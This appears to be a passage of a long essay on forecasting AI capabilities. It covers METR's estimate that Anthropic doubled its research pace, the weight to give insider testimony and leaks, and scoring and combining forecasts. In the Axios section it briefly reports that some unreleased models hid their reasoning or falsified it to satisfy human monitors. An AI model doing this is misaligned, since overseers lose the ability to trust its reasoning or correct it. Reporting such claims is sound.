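The estimate for the best unreleased model anywhere should be larger, because the best of several models is usually ahead of the average. If three laboratories have equally good public models and independent lags, there is a 49% chance that at least one has a lag of nine months. The most advanced of their unreleased models is then about 8.5 points ahead of the public ones on average, which is close to the whole difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the lags aren't independent, since one government order can delay several companies at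 once, so the true figure is probably between 6 and 8.5 points.

These estimates are a little too high if the lag is counted from the end of pretraining, because a laboratory spends part of the time before release on the later training that makes a model useful. A base model finished five months ago isn't yet five months better than the public one. The estimates are too low if the concern is what staff or a thief could do with the model, because the index doesn't include the effect of removing its safeguards or spending a thousand times as much on a single task.

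## Weighing what insiders, outside evaluators and leaks say

An estimate that unreleased models are about six points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index uses only public evidence. Some people know more. Staff use the models every day, a few outside evaluators have seen internal data, and now and then somebody posts what looks like a trace of a new model. A forecaster can't repeat their observations, so she has to judge how much their word is worth. Four questions help:

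- What could the source observe? An engineer who trains a model knows its test scores but may know nothing about a rival's.
- What does the source gain if people believe it? An employee who owns shares may lose money by frightening customers, so a warning from her is more credible than a boast.
- Is the source independent of the others? Ten people who watched the same demonstration are closer to one witness than to ten.
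- What is the source forbidden to say? An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may have to leave out the best evidence for her conclusion.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most informative testimony so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees, and Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing power and headcount figures, staff surveys, and records of how much code its teams wrote. thezvi reports that METR believes the two employees it worked with most closely know more than anyone else at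 the company about measuring the speed-up.

Anthropic withheld a few items from METR that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic. Relying on METR's findings therefore also means relying on Anthropic's records.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic did let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR also depends on laboratories for continued access, which could make it lenient. But in May it published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, pointing out, among other faults, that the company had counted a missing survey answer as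 a "no". Anthropic still let METR's staff in three months later.

An evaluator worried about AI could also err towards alarm, but METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration. Research tends to get harder as it advances, and it depends on growing computing power, so METR reasoned that a marked speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Evaluators who report the opposite of what they expected are less likely to have been misled by bias.

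### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team had some internal disagreements.

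The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own index, the AECI. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
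| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow to use alone. It accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lowest estimate this produced was 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly sped up at all. The index alone doesn't establish a doubling, and METR's judgement rests partly on evidence the public can't see.

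Including the newer unreleased models raises the figure only from 1.7 to 1.9, but they are more useful for judging whether Anthropic's pace changed for good or its scores jumped once, at Mythos. Scores kept rising at the faster rate with these models, which makes a lasting change more plausible. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, and found that this also fits the data quite well. In that version, the line is 1.63 times as steep after Mythos as before, so part of METR's 1.9 would be a one-time gain.

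METR gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison.

METR also listed broader ways it could be wrong. It may be overestimating the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has at times understated how much more the models could do in practice.

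### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get faster by increasing its training compute more quickly. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, that means AI raised it from 1 to 1.8 and other causes added 0.2. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

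Other causes probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't explain why it has lasted.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation of Anthropic's speed-up under which it would last without any help from AI researchers. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough at the time. So Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later.

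This fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers, since a company that is catching up speeds up more than the frontier does. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that the cause has shifted towards AI over the past year, but much of the evidence for that view is secret. The explanations imply different results for 2027. If the cause was a one-time improvement in training, Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight line at the new rate. If the cause is AI, each better model should speed up research further, and the line should bend upwards.

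### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, but METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose whether they depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

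Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish added that they were commercially sensitive. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a "roadmap" for rivals would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is plausible, because an explanation of what doubled a laboratory's pace would be valuable to any competitor. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and it could have given the same reason for removing something embarrassing.

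METR had already seen the redacted evidence when it settled on "about twice". Some readers take the redactions as a sign that the truth is more alarming than the published figures, but raising the estimate for that reason would double-count the evidence. METR also found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its safety policy. On 4 December the company published its log-perplexity curve, which can't show whether AI caused the improvement. A useful analysis would give the scores and dates of the unreleased models, so that outsiders could fit the trend themselves.

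### Two versions of one risk report

METR's second document of 5 November compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The company also wrote that it had become less confident of still being below its threshold, SiliconANGLE reports.

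The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

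Both wordings are consistent with 1.97, but someone who read only that the factor was below two might have guessed 1.5 and missed almost half of the increase.

The number two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To cross it, Anthropic's progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. The company therefore has a reason to prefer a figure just below two, whether or not this influenced the wording.

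Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Although she works at METR, she took no part in the assessment and has read only the public version of the report, so her judgement adds little to METR's evidence. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on the baseline. If its fastest earlier stretch was well above its average from March 2024 to October 2025, doubling that average isn't enough.

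### Why a twelvefold gain is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji on how much more productive the company's best internal model made them. The average in October was about 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model, according to The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. It also pointed out that speeding up individuals isn't the same as speeding up a company.

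That difference can be large. Suppose a research team spends half of a project's time writing code and half waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 54% of its former time (half of the old total plus a twelfth of the other half). Even if the staff are exactly right about their coding, the whole project is only 1.85 times as fast.

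The extra work may also be worth less. When a researcher runs ten experiments instead of one, the added experiments mostly test ideas she once thought weren't worth two days of effort. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Even those estimates may be too high, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

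Anthropic's earlier claim that Mythos made its staff four times as productive met the same doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means the company would do just as well without any AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

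Records of what people produced are harder to exaggerate than answers to a poll. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Not all of his colleagues agree. He also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when a model writes most of it. Even if each researcher's output did double, the company's progress could speed up by less, because the researchers share a limited supply of chips.

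The polls still provide a little information. If staff always exaggerate by about the same factor, the rise from roughly 6 to 12 suggests that the newer model was more useful to them. Estimating how much the company has accelerated requires other evidence.

### More than two dozen unnamed sources

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some wanted the companies to keep the best models for internal use, while others thought they should stop training new ones.

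So many sources are good evidence that the dispute is real and that people close to it are worried. More than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, and employees who own shares have little to gain from reports that their products can't be sold.

They can't establish how common the worry is. Suppose the two companies have 5,000 technical staff between them, and 150 are alarmed. If one in five of the alarmed staff would talk to a reporter, but only one in 500 of the others, the reporter would find about 30 alarmed sources and ten calm ones. About three quarters of her sources would be alarmed, compared with 3% of the staff.

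Their testimony about capability is even weaker. "Far more powerful" is vague, and Mills gives no scores, tasks or model names to make it specific. Some of the sources may be repeating what colleagues told them or reacting to the same internal results. The public examples in her article, the Riemann proof and the attack on Hugging Face, had already been in the news, so a forecaster shouldn't count them again. A model can also be too unsafe to release without being much more capable. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, for example, because of a failure of control.

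An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had delayed pretraining one recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that its internal models are stronger than its public ones.

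Anthropic had said so itself. In August it disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and said it didn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A formal risk report from a named company, written shortly before it sells shares, is better evidence that the model exists than claims from anonymous employees.

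### Traces of models

Leaks are worse than testimony in one respect, because often nobody knows who the source is. In early November the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức collected several traces of supposed new models, none of which their makers had confirmed:

- Some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found "gpt-6.2-astra" on their usage pages. A screenshot attributed 19.8% of one account's requests between 26 October and 1 November to it.
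- Somebody posted a picture of hidden code from Anthropic's website containing the label "Mythos 5.5". The label was gone the next day.
- LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models, automatically added an entry for "claude-fable-5-5" after detecting the name in Microsoft's Azure catalogue. Its maintainers removed the entry when they could find no confirmation from Azure.
- A user called burner22 uploaded a repository named "numbat" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People passed it around as a version of the next Mythos saved during training.

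The repository was a fake. A model consists of large arrays of numbers produced by months of training, but outsiders found that they could regenerate the arrays in "numbat" from its file names. The arrays were probably just random numbers.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, which confirmed the Codex trace. But the screenshot showed only that the name existed and that some requests went to it, so anyone who inferred a large leap in ability from the new number would have been guessing. Labels can be even less informative, since a web designer may prepare a page before anyone has settled the product's final form.

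Several leaks can appear to confirm one another when they don't. After people heard of Fable 5.5, users began to share animations and a 66-second film that they attributed to it, with no independent check. Somebody who wanted attention could have made the film with an existing model and labelled it Fable 5.5. Such a film is mostly evidence of how widely the rumour has spread, so it deserves little weight in a forecast.

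A leak deserves more weight if the person who found it couldn't easily have faked it and others can examine the same thing. "Numbat" didn't meet either condition for long. The usage page was stronger evidence because several users reported seeing it in their own accounts, although outsiders saw only screenshots.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. They must also report serious safety incidents to the office. The public can't obtain the summaries through records requests. The Act also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, which gives insiders a safer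 route than talking to a journalist.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets the criteria for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than a certain amount of compute. Most other duties begin when the developer puts the model on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that only staff use. Neither law requires a company to tell the public how capable such a model is. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would at least let legislators read what METR could not publish.

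### Revising the estimate of the gap

The outside estimate put a typical unreleased model about 5.75 index points ahead of its public counterpart if progress continued at its usual pace, and 11.5 points ahead if the pace had doubled. Suppose that before METR's report a forecaster gave a 30% chance that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Her probability-weighted average for Anthropic's lead was then about 7.5 points.

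She thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the pace had doubled. She also needs to estimate the chance that METR would report a doubling even if the pace hadn't changed, and the more she trusts METR, the lower that estimate will be. METR could make such a mistake because Anthropic's scores were misleading or because it misread them.

| Chance of the same report if the pace had not changed | Probability of a doubling | Average gap | Ratio of time horizons |
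|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 10.2 points | 4.1 |
| 20% | 63% | 9.4 points | 3.7 |
| 40% | 46% | 8.4 points | 3.2 |
| 80% (the report is worthless) | 30% | 7.5 points | 2.8 |

The last column uses the five-point rule of thumb. At 20%, which seems reasonable for a careful evaluator that couldn't run the models itself, the gap rises by about two points. The difference between strong trust and none is less than three points, which is smaller than METR's own uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same release lags give a gap of 7.5 points, and if it is three times the old one, the gap is 17 points.

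METR's data also give mixed evidence about the lags. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July. If all three of its recent internal models are better than anything public, as Rodriguez describes them, then in early November customers still had nothing as good as a model more than three months old. But dprkay's comparison puts two internal versions less than two points above their public counterparts. The average lag of 4.6 months can stay as it is until Anthropic publishes more dates and scores.

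For OpenAI or Google the revision should be smaller, since METR studied only Anthropic. If we use the 1.4 figure instead of a doubling for all developers, the gap is about eight points.

A forecaster's trust in METR matters more for predicting next year than for judging the present gap. She can see Anthropic's faster progress in the public index scores without relying on METR. But only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence behind the conclusions that AI causes most of that faster progress and that no serious bottleneck is in sight. If she accepts both conclusions, she should expect Anthropic's pace to rise again in 2027. If she accepts neither, she has little reason to expect progress faster than the present rate.

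## Updating, scoring and publishing a forecast

A forecaster with moderate trust in METR ended up 63% sure that Anthropic had doubled its pace. If somebody later shows that the pace never changed, that alone won't mean her forecast was bad, because she gave that outcome a 37% chance. She has to score many forecasts to find out whether her probabilities are good.

### Two scoring rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

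Brier score = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score uses only q, the probability she gave to whatever actually happened:

log score = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

Lower scores are again better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.69. The formula is the same as for log-perplexity, with events in place of tokens, so OpenAI grades its base models by the same rule that a tournament can use for people.

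Under both rules, a forecaster does best on average by stating what she believes. If she believes p but announces r, her expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when r equals p. The rules differ most on near-certainty. If an event doesn't happen, having said 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic one, from 2.3 to 4.6. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite log score and can never recover.

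Two imaginary forecasters answered three questions about 2026, and the outcomes are now known. One question concerns the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems.

| Question | Outcome | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model score at least 30% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of the year? | Yes | 95% | 70% |
| Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least three hours by the end of the year? | Yes | 90% | 60% |
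| Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October? | No | 90% | 60% |
| Brier score | | 0.274 | 0.203 |
| Log score | | 0.820 | 0.595 |

The cautious forecaster scores better under both rules, and the confident one does worse than somebody who said 50% every time. But the result depends on one question. If OpenAI had released the model, the confident forecaster would have had the better Brier score, 0.008 against 0.137.

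Three questions are too few to show which forecaster is better, because the worse one would get the better score about a quarter of the time. If the events are independent and the confident forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, there is still a 23% chance that at least one event fails to happen, and a single failure makes her lose. If the cautious forecaster's probabilities are right instead, there is a 25% chance that all three events happen and the confident forecaster wins.

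Suppose two forecasters answer 30 independent questions, one always saying 90% and the other always saying 60%, and one of them has the probability right. The other will get the better score less than 5% of the time. But questions about AI are rarely independent, because one strong model can settle a dozen of them in a week.

A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Sempere cites a study in which experts who predicted slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. Somebody who gives a probability of 8% to every event in a set where 8% of them happen scores about the same, so 0.07 may reflect good judgement or easy questions. For AI capabilities, the obvious comparison is the baseline trend line, because a forecaster who can't beat it isn't adding anything to it.

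Scoring also changes how forecasters behave. Sempere points out that forecasters who compete for the best score have a reason to keep what they know to themselves, and that Metaculus's scoring rewarded people for answering many questions, which left little time to research each one. Organisers can score teams instead of individuals, so that members gain by sharing what they know.

### How past forecasts turned out

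Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the median forecast for that score was about five years too late.

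The miss looks smaller when counted in problems instead of percentages. As a reader noted under the institute's post, the test has only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get five or more right in about one test in 20. If ten models of that strength took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get five or more right is about 40%. This only partly excuses the panel, because the question asked for the best score and forecasters should have allowed for luck.

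The panel also underestimated METR's 80% time horizon. In April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median forecast for the longest such horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

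An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. All three of METR's fits at 50% success showed faster doubling, and METR finds similar trends at 80%. The experts would have forecast more accurately by extending the trend.

Forecasts of general AI are harder to score because none has resolved yet, but we can track how they change. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, got a median date for "high-level machine intelligence" of about 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, just after ChatGPT came out. Sarma and colleagues note that a survey's framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, which is as much as the whole change. Framing probably doesn't explain the drop, since the surveys kept the same definition,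 but its effect on answers shows that people aren't firmly committed to such dates.

The 2016 survey also asked about narrower tasks, and its forecasts were too late for some and too early for others. Respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do so about three years earlier. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which didn't happen.

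Metaculus dates have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that they fell from about 50 years away to about five years after 2025, even for questions that require robotics. By late July 2026, the "general" date was a couple of years later, at October 2032. The "weakly general" date was around 2026 in the spring of 2023 and August 2028 in July 2026. It slipped by about two years while more than three years passed, so the expected wait shortened from about three years to two.

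Some predictions that advanced AI would arrive soon failed outright. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though its authors' own grading shows a much smaller error.

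### Do the errors run one way?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks over a year or two. The institute found the same in an earlier paper on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Bold predictions about whole occupations, however, have mostly overestimated progress. A forecaster who learns only from the benchmarks will shift every forecast toward faster progress, including those about occupations, where the record suggests shifting toward slower progress.

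I doubt that benchmark questions are a fair test of wider forecasts. People write questions about tests that laboratories are working on, and laboratories work on what they can measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models had no external tools, Epoch AI did not see the same acceleration, though it had too little early data to be sure. The failed predictions aren't a fair sample either, since people remember Simon's and Hinton's for their boldness.

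The misses on benchmarks also reflect fewer separate mistakes than their number suggests. If five forecasts made in 2025 were too low because everyone underestimated the same training method, the five misses are closer to one mistake than to five.

Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may have learned habits that fail on long-term ones. Sempere's example is the rule that things change more slowly than people expect, which works well over a few months but may mislead over decades. Forecasters also have no incentive to answer some of the most important questions honestly. If a tournament offers a prize for predicting whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, those who correctly say "yes" win money that hardly matters by then, so forecasters are better off saying "no".

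### Before METR's November report

METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace surprised many people who follow AI closely, including several who had put their expectations in writing. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30% (Greenblatt 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*; SWE is software engineering). His reasons, in the version on Redwood Research's site, included a large expected increase in training compute and further gains from better software around the models. Yet by thezvi's account, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

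By the end of May, Todd thought that an acceleration led by Anthropic was possible but that it was "too early to tell" (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its technical document for Opus 5.5.

These forecasts look too low, but nobody can score them as wrong yet. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. His number also seems to cover only the effect of AI, while METR's includes everything else that made Anthropic faster.

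thezvi thinks that anyone who made a major update in November must have made a mistake earlier, because laboratory staff had been saying much the same for months. That is too strict. A forecaster who gave a doubling a 30% chance and then moved to 63% may have been perfectly reasonable both times. It would be a bad sign if her updates across many unrelated questions kept going the same way, since she could then have predicted them.

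### Combining several forecasters

Suppose five forecasters give 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90% for the same event. The mean is 30% and the median is 20%. A third way to combine the forecasts is to convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), average those, and convert the result back, which gives 23%.

If the most sceptical forecaster says 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean and the median stay at 30% and 20%, but the log-odds average drops to 9%. The two forecasts are far apart in log-odds, so one careless near-zero forecast can pull down the group's average.

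The mean of a group's forecasts suits a group whose members hold rival theories, one of which may be right. The median limits the influence of people who answer carelessly or for show. Averaging log-odds works best when each person has seen different evidence. In tournaments on political questions, it has tended to be more accurate than the plain mean, especially when organisers then move the result further from 50%.

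The push is needed because separate evidence adds up, and an average doesn't reflect that. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Both move to 80%, so any average of their forecasts is also 80%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the ratios, get odds of 16 to 1, and be 94% sure. But if both forecasters read the same METR report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and 80% is already the right answer.

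Shared sources therefore make agreement look stronger than it is. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation ρ, their mean is about as accurate as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a hundred people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. People who forecast AI read the same few documents from METR, Epoch AI and the laboratories, so a correlation of that size wouldn't be surprising. For such a group, an unadjusted median is probably the safest choice, printed with the spread. The institute's median expert puts AGI at 2050 if it comes this century, for instance, but also gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2065.

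### Asking the models

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether AI models can forecast scientific progress. The researchers turned 4,760 results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into 17,429 questions and put them to six models. The main findings cover events after each model's training data ended.

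GPT-5.4 picked the correct method behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% on predicting whether an advance would happen at all, and no model scored above 52.6%. Newer models weren't improving at that second task. The older GPT-4o scored 51.9% on it, though it picked the correct method only 53% of the time.

One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 incorrectly predicted that they would not. When asked for the date of the result, it predicted November 2029.

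All six models gave dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and by almost three years for GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from the study's design, because every event the models had to date had already happened by March 2026. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who thinks a discovery is equally likely in each of the next four years would give the end of the second year as her median date. If only discoveries from the first two years are scored, that date will look late every time.

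The yes-or-no questions were also very hard. Some were real findings with a detail altered, and many human experts might struggle to tell them from the originals in advance. The models did no better than chance. Wu and colleagues report that they did worse than someone who always answers no, who would get 57%, but only the models' scores had been corrected for a habit of favouring one answer. With the same correction, always answering no would score 50%.

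Stronger models have appeared since, and forecasting world events differs from forecasting laboratory findings. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on real-world questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, which introduced an update to ForecastBench, the institute contrasted Nate Silver's guess that AI needs 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters with Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two. A reader objected that the institute compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and crowds usually forecast better than their individual members. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a later survey made superforecasters sound more enthusiastic about AI forecasting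 than they were.

On this evidence, a model is useful for listing ways something could happen, but its probability estimate deserves little weight until the model has a scored record on similar questions.

### A routine for changing an estimate

The best time to decide what a piece of evidence means is before it arrives. In October the forecaster who gave a doubling at Anthropic a 30% chance could have written down how she would respond to METR's study: 63% if it reported a doubling and 10% if it didn't. By her estimates of METR's reliability, the chance of such a report was 38%, and

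0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% ≈ 30%

A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If every result she can imagine would raise her estimate, she should raise it now.

METR (2025) tried this with a group. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what acceleration they would expect under several hypothetical conditions. Readers of a later result can then compare their reaction with forecasts made before anyone knew the answer.

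Redwood Research made a similar commitment when Anthropic said that Mythos had made its staff four times as productive. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research guessed that about fivefold would be enough, and interpreted the *AI 2027* group's timeline model as implying about eightfold. By October, staff were reporting a 12-fold uplift and METR saw that progress had doubled. If AI caused most of that doubling, Anthropic's estimate was far too high, and it was even further off if staff were exaggerating their uplift.

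After the report, Cotra worked backwards from the doubling of progress to the uplift it would require. Part of all progress comes from more computing power, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double total progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about ten times. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but she knew their figure when she chose her assumptions, so the match is weaker evidence than Redwood's guess from months before.

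She has also been unusually open about her own revisions. On 14 January she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. Nobody can say yet which forecast was closer, because METR doesn't trust its measurements in this range. But both are dated and public, so anyone can check them if METR finds a reliable way to measure horizons this long.

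A log makes this kind of record easy to keep. Here is one for the question of whether Anthropic's pace has doubled:

| Date (2026) | What arrived | New evidence about the pace? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Nothing. She writes down 63% and 10% as the planned responses to METR | | 30% |
| 5 November | METR reports about twice the earlier pace | Yes, as planned | 63% |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | No, it relies on METR's public report | 63% |
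| 24 November | Axios on alarmed employees | Hardly any, since it concerns strength and safety | 63% |
| 4 December | Anthropic's log-perplexity curve | A little, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 | 65% |

The third column helps the forecaster notice when her mood is changing her estimate. After a week of frightening headlines, 63% may feel too low, but if she can't name a fact that isn't already in the log, the number should stay the same. Greenblatt warned that his own probabilities were unstable on reflection. A forecaster can measure her instability by answering the same question a week later without looking at her first answer. If her answers vary between 55% and 70% with no news, a move from 63% to 65% is too small to distinguish from that variation.

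The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact. The average rose by only 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. They had all lived through the same nine months of news, so some of that movement was probably noise.

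### What readers hear

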